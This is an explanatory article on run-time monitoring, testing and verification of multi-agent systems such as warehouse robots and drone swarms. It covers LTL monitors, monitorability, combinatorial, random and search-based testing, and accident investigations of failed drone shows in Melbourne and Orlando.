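# Run-time testing and verification of autonomous multi-agent systems in uncertain environments and configurations

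## What is checked while the system runs, and how

Run-time testing and verification means checking a system against its requirements while it runs. It grew out of software engineering and formal logic, and it matters most for systems that meet conditions nobody tested beforehand, such as drone swarms, underwater vehicles, and teams of language-model agents (programs in which a language model picks the next action).

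In this field, an agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not a central controller directs them. For example, three warehouse robots, A, B and C, carry parcels from the shelves to a packing station, and each must pass through an aisle that fits only one robot. A traffic program gives them clearance to enter the aisle. The robots choose their own routes and speeds, but a slow robot in the aisle delays the other two.

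A requirement is a statement of what the system must do or avoid, precise enough to check. The warehouse owner might write down these four, counting time in steps of the warehouse clock:

- There are never two robots in the aisle at once.
- A robot does not enter the aisle until it has clearance.
- The parcel eventually arrives.
- The parcel arrives within 60 steps.

Although the requirements look similar when written down, a program that monitors the robots can refute but never confirm some of them, and confirm but never refute others.

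The aisle has a much larger real counterpart in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado fills orders with robots that run on a grid of rails. According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, a 2020 magazine article, each robot gets clearance to move to a location and reports a square as free once it has left, and this guarantees that robots won't collide even when one breaks down. A central system plans the moves and contacts every robot ten times a second, so the Erith robots have less freedom than A, B and C. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided and started a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and hurt nobody, but gives no reason for the collision. Around 100 firefighters attended, and some 800 staff had left the building before they arrived, according to London Fire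 Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Whatever the cause, the design did not prevent the collision, which is a clear reason to also check such systems while they run.

### What the designers do not know

*A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng) defines uncertainty as a state of incomplete or inconsistent knowledge in which a system cannot determine which of two or more alternative states is true. For the traffic program, the two states might be an empty aisle and an aisle where robot B is standing with a dead radio.

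Their taxonomy lists 26 sources of uncertainty, such as a missing requirement, an unexplored design or a sensor that fails during operation, and groups them by the stage at which each arises. Uncertainty that developers leave unresolved at one stage carries over to the next, and the running system has to cope with what remains. Some of the sources are mundane. A thermometer with a precision of one degree cannot distinguish 37.0 °C from 37.9 °C, which in a human patient is the difference between health and fever. Likewise, a position sensor that is off by half a metre cannot establish whether robot B is just inside the aisle or just outside it. In one of their case studies, sensor noise kept an intelligent vehicle from accurately computing its speed and its distance to another vehicle, and in some scenarios the two collided.

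Ramirez and colleagues also separate uncertainty about the system from uncertainty about its environment, a distinction that is useful for multi-agent systems. Environmental uncertainty means not knowing which outside conditions the system will meet, such as a fallen pallet, a worker on foot or lost radio messages. Configuration uncertainty means not knowing which settings, team members, software versions or connections the system will have when it meets them. For example, the night shift may have replaced robot C with a newer model that needs a longer distance to brake. An operating context is one combination of outside conditions and settings, and there are far too many to test each one before release.

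*Living With Uncertainty in the Age of Runtime Models*, by Giese, Bencomo and colleagues, divides uncertainty differently, by the nature of the ignorance. Its example is also a trio of robots, which carry pucks through a small factory. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when the designers do not yet know which operations a robot will offer. Randomized uncertainty comes from noise and chance. Linguistic uncertainty comes from vague words, such as the factory's goals of "high throughput" and "low energy consumption". A system can gain missing knowledge as it operates, and repeated measurement can reduce the effect of noise, but no sensor helps with "high throughput" until somebody puts a number on it. Uncertainty does not always shrink as a system gathers experience. Giese and colleagues note that a robot can hardly keep its map accurate if people and other moving obstacles keep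 appearing and disappearing.

### Monitoring, testing and verifying in operation

Engineers use two older methods, testing and model checking, before release. In testing, they give the system chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the ones they expect, which covers only the inputs they thought of. Model checking examines every execution of a mathematical model of the system to determine whether a property written in formal logic holds. If it holds in every execution, the property is proved for the model, but not necessarily for the real system. The number of states also grows so quickly that a model of three robots, their batteries, the aisle and everyone who might walk through it soon becomes too large to explore.

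Run-time checks examine the real system in its real surroundings, but they cover only the executions that occur. The least demanding form is run-time requirements monitoring, which measures whether, or how far, the system meets its requirements. The monitor applies a rule to measurements and returns either a degree of satisfaction or a yes or no. If the owner wants 40 parcels an hour and the robots deliver 32, the monitor might report 0.8, but the owner could not tell from this figure which robot is at fault.

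Run-time testing interferes more because it executes test cases on the system during operation. It needs inputs, expected results and a safe moment to run, and it returns a pass or a fail for each case. On a quiet night the traffic program could give robot B clearance, withdraw it at once, and check that B stops short of the aisle. This tests a situation that ordinary deliveries may never have produced, but it occupies a working robot and, if B fails to brake, sends it into the aisle. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, 2021) reviews 80 studies of testing in the field, which aims to find faults that in-house testing misses. Some techniques run the tests on the same instance that customers are using, and some on a separate copy in the production environment. Others run the tests in house and take only data from the field, which is safer for customers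 but less like real operating conditions.

Run-time verification checks a trace, the sequence of events or states observed during one execution, against a formal specification. A program called a monitor reads the trace and returns a verdict on whether the specified property holds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, explain how this differs from model checking. The specification defines a set of permitted executions. A model checker must establish that every execution of the system belongs to this set, whereas a monitor checks only whether the observed execution does. Monitoring usually takes far less computation. It also requires no model, so it works even on a robot whose manufacturer keeps the code secret. A monitor can also serve as a test oracle, the component that judges a test's outputs, but it supplies no inputs. Engineers can therefore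 use a test to create the situation and a monitor to judge the result.

The term run-time verification also covers re-verifying an updated model while the system runs. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that many variables unknown at design time, such as network delay, have known values during operation. The checker can then concentrate on the current state and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, which makes state explosion more manageable.

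Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) stress in *Uncertainty in runtime verification* that the absence of an observed violation does not show that the whole system is correct. Monitors also compete with the program for resources, and the extra code that extracts the trace can slow the program down. A monitor by itself only detects violations. Run-time enforcement goes further and uses the monitor's verdict to block or change an action before it takes effect.

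### The adaptation loop

A self-adaptive system changes its own configuration while running, in response to what it observes. The standard reference design is a loop that Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess proposed for IBM's autonomic computing initiative. Its four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) use shared knowledge. Suppose a pallet falls into the aisle. The monitoring stage collects positions and travel times. The analysis stage compares these with the requirements and finds that parcels now take 75 steps. The planning stage works out routes round the back of the shelves, and the execution stage sends them to the robots. The shared knowledge consists of the map, the list of robots with their software versions, and the requirements.

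The loop can itself cause harm. A new plan may violate a requirement that the old one met, and so may the switch between plans. For a few seconds, robot A may follow the new map while robot B follows the old one, and both hold what looks like a valid clearance for the same aisle. Cheng and colleagues therefore pair each stage of the loop with an assurance task. During monitoring and analysis, the system looks for violations that have happened or could happen. It checks each plan against the requirements before any robot acts on it. After execution, it checks that it is still in a safe state and has achieved the intended properties.

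Requirements monitoring and trace monitors feed the analysis stage. Re-verifying an updated model belongs with planning, because it can reject a plan before the plan is executed. Run-time tests are most useful just after execution, when the new configuration is in place but untried. The tests may themselves need revision, since a test written for the old route can be meaningless on the new one. The adaptation also has its own requirements, such as settling time, which is the time from detecting the need for a change to reaching the desired state. For example, if a fleet needs an hour to find its way around an obstruction that lasts ten minutes, it would be better to wait.

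### Always, eventually, until

A monitor needs its requirement stated unambiguously, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. LTL treats an execution as an endless sequence of steps and records which basic statements are true at each step. Four statements are enough for the warehouse: *two* (there are two robots in the aisle), *enter* (this robot enters the aisle), *clear* (this robot receives clearance) and *arrived* (the parcel is at the packing station).

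To the "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) of ordinary logic LTL adds operators for time. "Always φ", written G φ, holds if φ is true now and at every later step. "Eventually φ", written F φ, holds if φ is true now or at some later step, and X φ holds if φ is true at the next step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds at step i if there is some step k ≥ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k. Until and next are all one strictly needs, because F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. The owner's four requirements become:

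- G ¬two
- ¬enter U clear
- F arrived
- F≤60 arrived, short for arrived ∨ X arrived ∨ X X arrived and so on, up to sixty X's

### A monitor for the clearance rule

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite execution, but a monitor observes only a finite beginning. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a formula φ and the trace so far, u, the verdict is true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ, false if none does, and undecided otherwise.

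The clearance rule, ¬enter U clear, has the same form as the worked example, in which a C++ program must not start a thread until it has finished initialising. The construction begins with two small automata, which move between a few states as they read the trace. One accepts executions that obey the rule. It stays in its initial state while the robot stays out, moves to its final state when clearance comes, and gets stuck if the robot enters without clearance. The other accepts executions that break the rule. It stays in its initial state while there is no clearance, moves to another state if the robot enters without it, and gets stuck if clearance comes first.

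Both automata then read the same trace. When the rule-obeying automaton is stuck, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is false. When the rule-breaking automaton is stuck, no continuation can violate it, and the verdict is true. As long as both can go on, the verdict is undecided. (For other formulas the construction must first weed out states from which no accepted infinite execution starts; here there are none.) Merging equivalent combinations leaves a monitor with three states, one for each verdict. Each robot gets its own copy:

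| Step | Robot A | Verdict | Robot B | Verdict | Robot C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaches | undecided | approaches | undecided | approaches | undecided |
| 2 | receives clearance | true | waits | undecided | waits | undecided |
| 3 | enters | true | enters | false | waits | undecided |
| 4 | leaves | true | receives clearance | false | waits | undecided |

Robots A and B are both in the aisle at step 3, so the separate monitor for G ¬two also turns to false. B's clearance at step 4 cannot change either verdict, because verdicts of true and false are permanent. Bollig (2026) proves this for monitors in general in *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay.

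The permanent verdict is a drawback for robot A. The formula covers only the first entry, so A could return the next day without clearance and the verdict would still be true. The simplest fix is to start a new monitor each time a robot leaves the aisle. "Until" also requires clearance to come eventually, so robot C breaks the rule if it waits at the entrance forever without clearance. An engineer who considers that harmless can write (¬enter U clear) ∨ G ¬enter instead. The monitor for this weaker formula is the same three-state machine, because no finite trace shows whether clearance will still come.

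A machine with three states is small, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues' implementation avoids the second exponential step by tracking the set of reachable states as the trace comes in, instead of building the whole machine beforehand.

### What a finite trace can settle

A single step with two robots in the aisle permanently violates G ¬two. No finite execution can confirm the property, because the next step could always put two robots there. Logicians call this a safety property, meaning that every execution that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy it. F arrived is a co-safety property, meaning that every execution that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can violate it. The monitor returns true once the parcel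 arrives. If the parcel has been missing for three weeks, the monitor still returns undecided, which is logically correct because the parcel may arrive tomorrow, but doesn't help the customer.

With a deadline, as in F≤60 arrived, the monitor can reach either verdict. The verdict is true when the parcel arrives in time, and false once the starting step and the next sixty have passed without an arrival. However, somebody has to choose the deadline, and a parcel that arrives one step late violates the property just as a lost one does.

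Owners usually care about every parcel, though, and the deadline helps less here. Suppose a robot carries one parcel at a time, and the requirement is G (pickup → F arrived), meaning that whenever it picks up a parcel, that parcel eventually arrives. The verdict stays undecided throughout the run, because a missing parcel could still arrive and a later one could still get lost. Adding the deadline gives G (pickup → F≤60 arrived), which is a safety property. One late parcel refutes it, but no finite trace can confirm it, because a later parcel could still be late.

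A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, which is a beginning of an execution after which the monitor can never reach a verdict of true or false. Bollig gives G F p, "p happens infinitely often", as a formula that is not monitorable. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some formulas that are neither, which contradicts what Bauer and colleagues describe as a popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. One of Bollig's examples has the form F p ∨ G r, which could express "robot A eventually docks, or its battery stays above 20% throughout". This formula has no ugly prefix because A's docking would make it true at any time. However, some executions of a monitorable formula never get a verdict. If the battery falls below 20% and A never docks, the requirement is violated, but the monitor returns undecided forever.

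All of this assumes that the system is a black box, meaning the monitor has only the trace to go on. With even a rough model of the system, the monitor can rule out continuations that the system cannot produce, and can then decide some requirements that it could not decide from the trace alone. Bollig describes a system in which, after some uneventful steps, exactly one of two things happens: an error, or a signal after which errors are impossible. A monitor with this model can confirm "no error ever occurs" when it receives the signal, which it could never do for a black box. In the warehouse, the signal might be that B and C have shut down for good, since A alone cannot put two robots in the aisle. But if the model is wrong and someone can switch B back on, two robots could still enter the aisle after the monitor has reported "true".

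### Faults that leave no mark on the trace

The monitors above received every event, but real monitors often do not. Taleb and colleagues list reasons such as faulty instrumentation, imprecise measurements, misconfigured access rules, and deliberate sampling to reduce overhead. Each robot also sees only part of what happens, and determining what one agent can infer about another's events is a separate problem.

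There are some gaps that no monitor can fill. Suppose robot B reports "moving" at every step, and its wheels can slip, which makes B's estimate of its own position wrong without changing its reports. In one execution, B moves forever without a fault. In another, the wheels slip at the third step and B keeps moving. The monitor receives "moving, moving, moving, moving" in both cases, so no calculation can tell them apart. B may now be in the aisle while its reports place it outside.

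This is one of four small systems that Bollig compares, and the other three show what would help the monitor detect a fault. In one, a fault always leads two steps later to a visible recovery mode that never occurs otherwise, so the monitor can establish the fault after a fixed delay. In another, the recovery mode also always follows, but after any number of steps. The monitor is then certain to detect the fault eventually, but the delay has no limit, and B could first cross the aisle many times with a wrong position. In the last, the robot sends no report at the step when the fault occurs, so the monitor can detect the fault from the missing report.

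The absence of a report is informative only if the monitor can detect that a step has passed. Bollig assumes it can for most of the notes, but mentions an alternative in which steps without a visible event are dropped from the trace. The missing report then leaves no gap, and the faulty execution looks like a healthy one again. A regular clock signal, which adds almost no overhead, lets the monitor find a fault it would otherwise miss.

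The logic can express this with one more operator, K. The formula K φ, read "the observer knows φ", holds if φ is true in every execution of the system that fits the observations so far. With P for "at some point up to now", the formula G (fault → F K P fault) requires that whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. The system with the slipping wheels and the unbroken reports does not satisfy this formula.

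When events are already missing, the methods that Taleb and colleagues survey mostly try to reconstruct them. Some fill each gap with every event that could have occurred there. Others build a probabilistic model of the system and return the probability that the property holds instead of a verdict. Both depend on assumptions about what the missing events could have been.

Designers with a model of the system can determine before deployment whether the observations will be enough to reveal a fault, and add a sensor if they won't be. This works when time is modeled in discrete steps. Bollig proves that with exact, real-valued timestamps, no algorithm can decide for every system whether an observer could ever learn that a hidden event has happened.

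## Why the combinations of conditions cannot all be tested in advance

Suppose the warehouse fleet grows to five robots, each with six settings: top speed, braking distance, the gap it keeps from the robot ahead, the battery level at which it goes to charge, how often it reports its position, and its software version. If each setting has three possible values, one robot has 3⁶ = 729 configurations, and five robots together have 729⁵ = 3³⁰, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. Eight yes-or-no conditions in the surroundings, such as whether a pallet has fallen into the aisle or the radio is losing messages, multiply the count by 2⁸ = 256, giving about 5.3 × 10¹⁶ operating contexts. A simulator that takes one millisecond per context would need about 1.7 million years to test them all.

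Most of this growth comes from differences between the robots. If the owner insists on the same six values for the whole fleet, only 729 × 256 = 186,624 contexts remain, and the simulator finishes in about three minutes. But a fleet rarely stays uniform. If a single robot may differ from the other four, the run takes about eight days. If the robots are interchangeable, so that swapping A's configuration with B's changes nothing, the simulator can skip duplicates. But five configurations can be arranged in at most 120 ways, so this only shortens the full run to about 14,000 years. Testing each robot on its own takes little time but doesn't cover encounters between robots in the aisle.

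These counts describe only the conditions at the start of a run. If each of the five robots carries out ten steps in a fixed order, their steps can interleave in 50!/(10!)⁵ ways, about 4.8 × 10³¹, in every context. Many of these orders have the same result, since it hardly matters whether A turns a corner before or after B reports its battery level, but it matters a lot which robot reaches the aisle first. If the robots adapt, their history matters too. Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, point out that a self-adaptive program may behave differently in the same conditions because of what it has learned in the meantime.

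### Agents that try another plan

Even a single agent can have too many possible behaviours to test. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts them for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common design in which the agent chooses from a library of plans. Each plan specifies which goal it serves and when it applies, and its steps are actions or further goals. In the paper's example, an agent with the goal of getting home can take the train if it believes one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or take the bus. If the trains turn out to be late, the train plan fails and the agent picks another that applies.

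Exact formulas can be derived if the tree of goals and plans is regular, meaning that every goal has *j* applicable plans, every plan above the lowest level has *k* subgoals, and there are *d* levels of goals. The agent achieves the subgoals one after another. If nothing fails, a goal at level *d* has n(d) = j × n(d−1)ᵏ successful executions, because the agent picks one of *j* plans and then achieves all *k* subgoals. At the lowest level, n(1) = j. With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, a goal has 2 successful executions at level 1, 2 × 2² = 8 at level 2, and 2 × 8² = 128 at level 3.

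Now let any action fail, and let the agent try the remaining plans when it does. A lowest-level goal with two one-action plans, a and b, has four successful executions instead of two: a works, b works, a fails and then b works, or b fails and then a works. There are also two executions in which both fail. One level up, each plan contains two such subgoals as well as actions of its own, and all the ways in which the first plan can fail may precede a success of the second. The numbers grow very quickly:

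| Levels of goals | Successful executions, no failure handling | Successful executions, with failure handling | Failed executions, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.8 × 10¹³ |

The program in the last row contains only 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, while the program in the last row has roughly 900 times as many successful executions alone.

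Removing failure handling would make the agent easier to test but much less reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate the effect for a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three levels, in which each action fails 5% of the time. The agent fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it. This assumes that an untried plan always applies. If there is also a 5% chance at each attempt that none does, the agent with failure handling fails 12.8% of the time.

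Even if we exclude executions with an implausible number of failures by assuming that at most one action in ten fails, the same tree still has about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful executions. The tree's regular shape is a more serious weakness, and Winikoff and Cranefield call it clearly unrealistic. They therefore also examined a workflow application from the carmaker Daimler, with an irregular tree of 57 goals. This tree has 294,912 successful executions without failure handling and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on whether the lowest plans are assumed to contain one action or four each.

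A tester may not need to cover every path, however. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis for branch coverage, a weaker standard that requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. The 62-action program then needs only 141 tests, and the most demanding of the four trees needs 10,777, although it has more than 10¹⁸⁴ paths. These numbers are feasible, but testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. A test suite could meet this standard by testing the bus plan once, without ever trying that plan after the agent has walked to the railway station and found the trains late. The path count probably overstates the work, because many paths differ in ways that don't matter, but the branch count understates it for any agent whose earlier actions change its situation. Both counts ignore the values of variables and cover only one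 agent with one goal, and several agents would add the possible interleavings of their actions.

### What more computing power would solve

The 5.3 × 10¹⁶ operating contexts are at least finite in number, so using more computers shortens the testing. A million simulators running in parallel would test them all in about 20 months, but adding a sixth robot would multiply that time by 729.

Engineers cannot test every value of a continuous quantity, such as the grip of the floor or the exact moment at which a pallet falls. They can divide the range into bands and test one value from each, but then they have to assume that the system behaves much the same throughout a band. Mandrioli and Maggio give an example of how a similar assumption can fail, although their quantity, video resolution, comes in steps. They ran four adaptation strategies for a video encoder on 160 sports videos from YouTube.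 Three of the four strategies made their largest error in frame size at 1080 lines, and for one of them that error was 40% larger than at any other resolution. An engineer who had tested only 360, 480, 720 and 2160 lines might well have missed this, because 1080 lies between two tested values and would seem to be covered.

More computing power does not help test a condition that nobody thought to list. Suppose a loose piece of plastic wrap can cover a robot's position sensor. If "sensor covered" is not among the eight outside conditions, the simulator could run all 5.3 × 10¹⁶ contexts without ever producing the fault. Self-adaptive systems are especially exposed to this problem. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that such systems exist to cope with changes and uncertainties that are hard or impossible to deal with before they run.

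### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing is based on the idea that a fault usually depends on a few conditions, whatever the others are. The tester therefore makes sure that every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, occurs in some test. These tests form a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per parameter. The reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing* defines a covering array as having strength *t* if, in any *t* columns, every possible combination of *t* values appears in at least one row.

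A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) contains a small array of strength two for three parameters with three values each. Here the parameters are the top speeds of robots A, B and C:

| Test | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | slow | fast |
| 2 | slow | medium | medium |
| 3 | slow | fast | slow |
| 4 | medium | slow | medium |
| 5 | medium | medium | slow |
| 6 | medium | fast | fast |
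| 7 | fast | slow | slow |
| 8 | fast | medium | fast |
| 9 | fast | fast | medium |

There are 27 combinations of speeds, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of speeds for any two robots. For example, A slow with C medium occurs in test 2, and B fast with C slow in test 3. Fewer than nine tests would not be enough, because A and B alone have nine pairs of speeds and each test includes only one of them. However, no test runs all three robots at the same speed, which is probably how the owner would normally run them. If the robots get in each other's way only when all three are fast, these nine tests would not detect the problem.

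The saving grows with the number of parameters. *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of 20 parameters with five values each, which have about 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations but need as few as 45 tests to cover all pairs. The five-robot warehouse has 38 parameters, with 5,467 pairs of values. A random test contains any given pair with a probability of at least 1/9, so some test always covers at least a ninth of the pairs still missing. After 74 such tests, fewer than one pair is left, so at most 74 tests are needed to cover them all. By the same argument, 322 tests are enough for all combinations of three values, and about 15,300 for all combinations of six. The simulator would run the 15,300 in about 15 seconds.

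Whether six is enough depends on how many factors real faults involve. In research between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two parameters caused most failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and all or nearly all involved at most six (*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*). In several other studies, tests of all combinations of four to six values detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. NIST still warns that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

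This evidence is good for ordinary software but weaker for teams of agents. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, treat covering all the combinations that can trigger a fault as equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The behaviour of robots that compete for an aisle does depend on such sequences. The result also applies to variables with a small set of discrete values, so it does not remove the problem of continuous quantities. Finally, the number of factors in a fault can grow with the team. A fault that needs one particular setting on each of five robots, together with lost radio messages, involves six factors, and with a sixth robot it could involve seven.

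In *Conversations*, an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a researcher in the field acknowledges that the evidence is also retrospective. It concerns known faults, and a fault that occurs only when nine conditions coincide is less likely to be found. The researcher also notes that testers must first identify the parameters and their values, so a covering array can include the plastic wrap only if somebody has thought of it.

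### Sampling at random

Engineers can draw tests at random instead of choosing them systematically, then calculate what the results imply. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is roughly 3. So if 3,000 random trials all pass, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper aimed particularly at surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns that an operation without complications so far is not necessarily safe.

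The formula does not include the number of possible contexts, so the bound is the same for 186,624 contexts as for 5.3 × 10¹⁶. It also holds for continuous quantities, as long as the engineers can draw their values at random. This makes sampling very attractive for multi-agent systems, but establishing a low failure rate takes many trials, and even a low rate can mean frequent failures in a busy system. If the robots enter the aisle 10,000 times a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand entries means ten failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure in a hundred days, the engineers need three million trials without a failure. A simulator that takes a millisecond per trial can run them in 50 minutes, but real robots would take far longer.

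Mandrioli and Maggio use a similar calculation to bound how badly a system performs. They run *n* random tests and record the worst result. If ε is the proportion of future cases that may turn out worse, the probability β that the tests missed all such cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In one example, a simulated service for chronically ill patients sends each request to one of several providers and adapts its choice when providers fail. In 500 tests, the worst average was 2.081 attempts per request. With ε = 0.02, β is about 0.00004, so they can claim with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of cases will be no worse than that. After only 250 tests, the confidence would have been 99.36%. The worst result came in test 226. The highest average before then was 1.848, so someone who stopped after 200 tests would have reported a better figure with apparently good confidence. The method gives no limit on how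 bad the remaining 2% can be.

These guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the engineers drew the tests. If they give each outside condition a 50% chance in the simulator, the result describes a warehouse that has a fallen pallet half the time. If they record ordinary weekdays, the result may not hold for the week before Christmas. Similarly, a drone swarm that flies well over open fields may not fly well among buildings. More trials make the engineers more confident in the result but do not correct for the wrong distribution.

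### Searching for the worst cases

Random testing spends most of its time on situations that the system handles easily. Search-based testing instead uses the result of each test to choose the next. In the warehouse, it could score each run by the smallest distance between any two robots, keep the runs with the closest encounters, alter their settings slightly and try again. This works if the settings that produce near misses are close to those that produce collisions. If a software fault appears only under one particular combination of settings, and similar combinations produce no near misses, the search is little better than random testing.

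*Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025) compared search with random testing on three simulated vessels, a tanker and two underwater vehicles. Each vessel follows a list of waypoints. The search had two competing aims, to keep changes to the waypoints small and to make the vessel's path unstable. It used a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the best compromises between these aims. Three versions of the search differed in their starting routes. Each version and the random method had 30 runs per vessel, with 10,000 simulations per run.

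On the tanker, all three versions of the search clearly beat random testing. On one underwater vehicle, two versions beat it, but the third, which started only from the original route and slight variations of it, did clearly worse than random. On the other underwater vehicle, the methods did not differ significantly. Nylænder and colleagues did not determine why the results differed between vessels, so an engineer with a fourth vessel could not tell beforehand whether search would be worth the effort. They also varied only the waypoints and kept the environment fixed.

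An older approach uses BDI agents to generate the tests. The flexibility that makes these agents hard to test can also make them useful for testing other systems. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) describes using them to test robots that work with people. Their tests covered more of the code than pseudorandom tests and about as much as tests derived by model checking, and the agents took less effort to build than the models. In a manufacturing task, their tests also exposed violations of requirements that the other methods missed.

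A search that finds a failure gives engineers a concrete case to repair, but if it finds none, they cannot apply the rule of three, because the search did not choose its tests independently at random. They may want to run a search to find faults, then test a fresh random sample to estimate how often the repaired system fails.

Covering arrays, simulated samples and searches all need a description of the possible conditions, and they cannot produce a condition that the description omits. To partly avoid this problem, Mandrioli and Maggio suggest running the real system with its real inputs and treating the recorded executions as the random sample. Plastic wrap covering a sensor then appears in the sample about as often as it does in operation. However, the executions must be independent, and two recordings taken a minute apart in the same warehouse are not, because the same pallet may be lying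 in the same place. Leaving a delay between recordings can help. The sample also represents the fleet only as it was when the recordings were made, so engineers must start counting failure-free trials again whenever the owner replaces a robot or updates its software.

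## Drone swarms: settings that fail in new surroundings

In a drone light show, several hundred small drones with coloured lamps form pictures in the night sky. Each drone follows its own list of timed waypoints, which the crew loads before take-off. The drones in one Melbourne show had no sensors to detect one another, so they avoided collisions only while each kept to its planned position and timing. Such drones have little autonomy, but accident investigators have examined two failed shows in detail, including the output of the run-time checks. The first show failed because of wind and the second because of wrong settings.

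### Wind over Victoria Harbour

On 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 drones from a wharf in Docklands, Melbourne, and lost 427 of them in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) attributes the loss to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The swarm met stronger wind shortly after launch, and wind of more than twice the limit on its way to the show area. The drones could not hold their positions, and many collided or crossed the geofence, an electronic boundary around the permitted area.

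Before the launch, the crew measured the wind on the ground with a handheld instrument. Four of the five readings in the last 40 minutes were between 5.5 and 7 metres per second, and the other was a brief gust of 15. The pilot remarked that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show, but the crew launched without measuring it. The operator's wind plan allowed the pilot to send up a single drone first, but the plan was not part of the usual checklists, and the pilot told investigators that, as far as they knew, it contained no such option. The crew had also run a test the night before, mainly to look for radio interference, but because of strong wind they let ten drones hover at 10 metres instead of flying the route.

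Once the swarm was in the air, the control software calculated the missing wind measurement from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed the highest value in a corner of the screen. This value passed the limit within ten seconds of the first reading. But the software gave no alert, and the crew did not know about the display because it had come with a recent update. The pilot said afterwards that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed it. The software measured the wind but left a person to compare it with the limit, so it did not work as a run-time monitor.

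Another check did raise warnings. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the software listed 45 drones with errors indicating they were out of position. Over the next half minute it added 78 more, for a total of 123, about a quarter of the swarm. The documentation classified these errors as informational, and the pilot was supposed to intervene only if a drone kept moving farther from its target. That rule is sensible for one stray drone, but 123 drones straying at once probably have a common cause. The swarm still moved off towards the show area automatically.

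The rule for single drones could also miss a collision. The software raised a "too far" error when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, and the plan kept drones about 1.5 metres apart. If two neighbours each drifted 0.6 metres towards the other, their centres would be only about 0.3 metres apart. Each drone is 0.36 metres wide, so they would touch before either triggered this error. A monitor has to compare the positions of pairs of drones to check their separation.

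About half a minute after the swarm moved off, the pilot tried to make it hold position. The first command had no effect because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every connected drone, but the wind was already too strong for them to hold position reliably. Ordering the whole swarm back to the launch site would probably have caused more collisions, since the drones could not avoid one another. Less than a minute later, the computer lost contact with almost 400 of them.

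The geofence is a form of run-time enforcement, because it acts without the pilot. A drone that crosses it turns back automatically, and if it stays outside, its motors shut down. An exclusion zone, which the crew keeps clear of people, is meant to contain any drone that falls. For a height of about 122 metres, the operator calculated a zone of 70 metres, assuming a drone at full speed with a tailwind of 8 metres per second. The crew's zone measured only 47 to 54 metres. The ATSB does not count the smaller zone among the causes of the accident, but it calculates that wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres. Even a 70-metre zone would therefore have protected the public only in the conditions the operator had designed it for.

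### A show centre in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, drones collided soon after take-off at a show beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One of them struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. The sky was clear, and a nearby weather station recorded a wind of only 6 knots (about 3 metres per second). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave its early findings in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The Orlando radio station WDBO reported the board's later conclusions in *NTSB* (2026).

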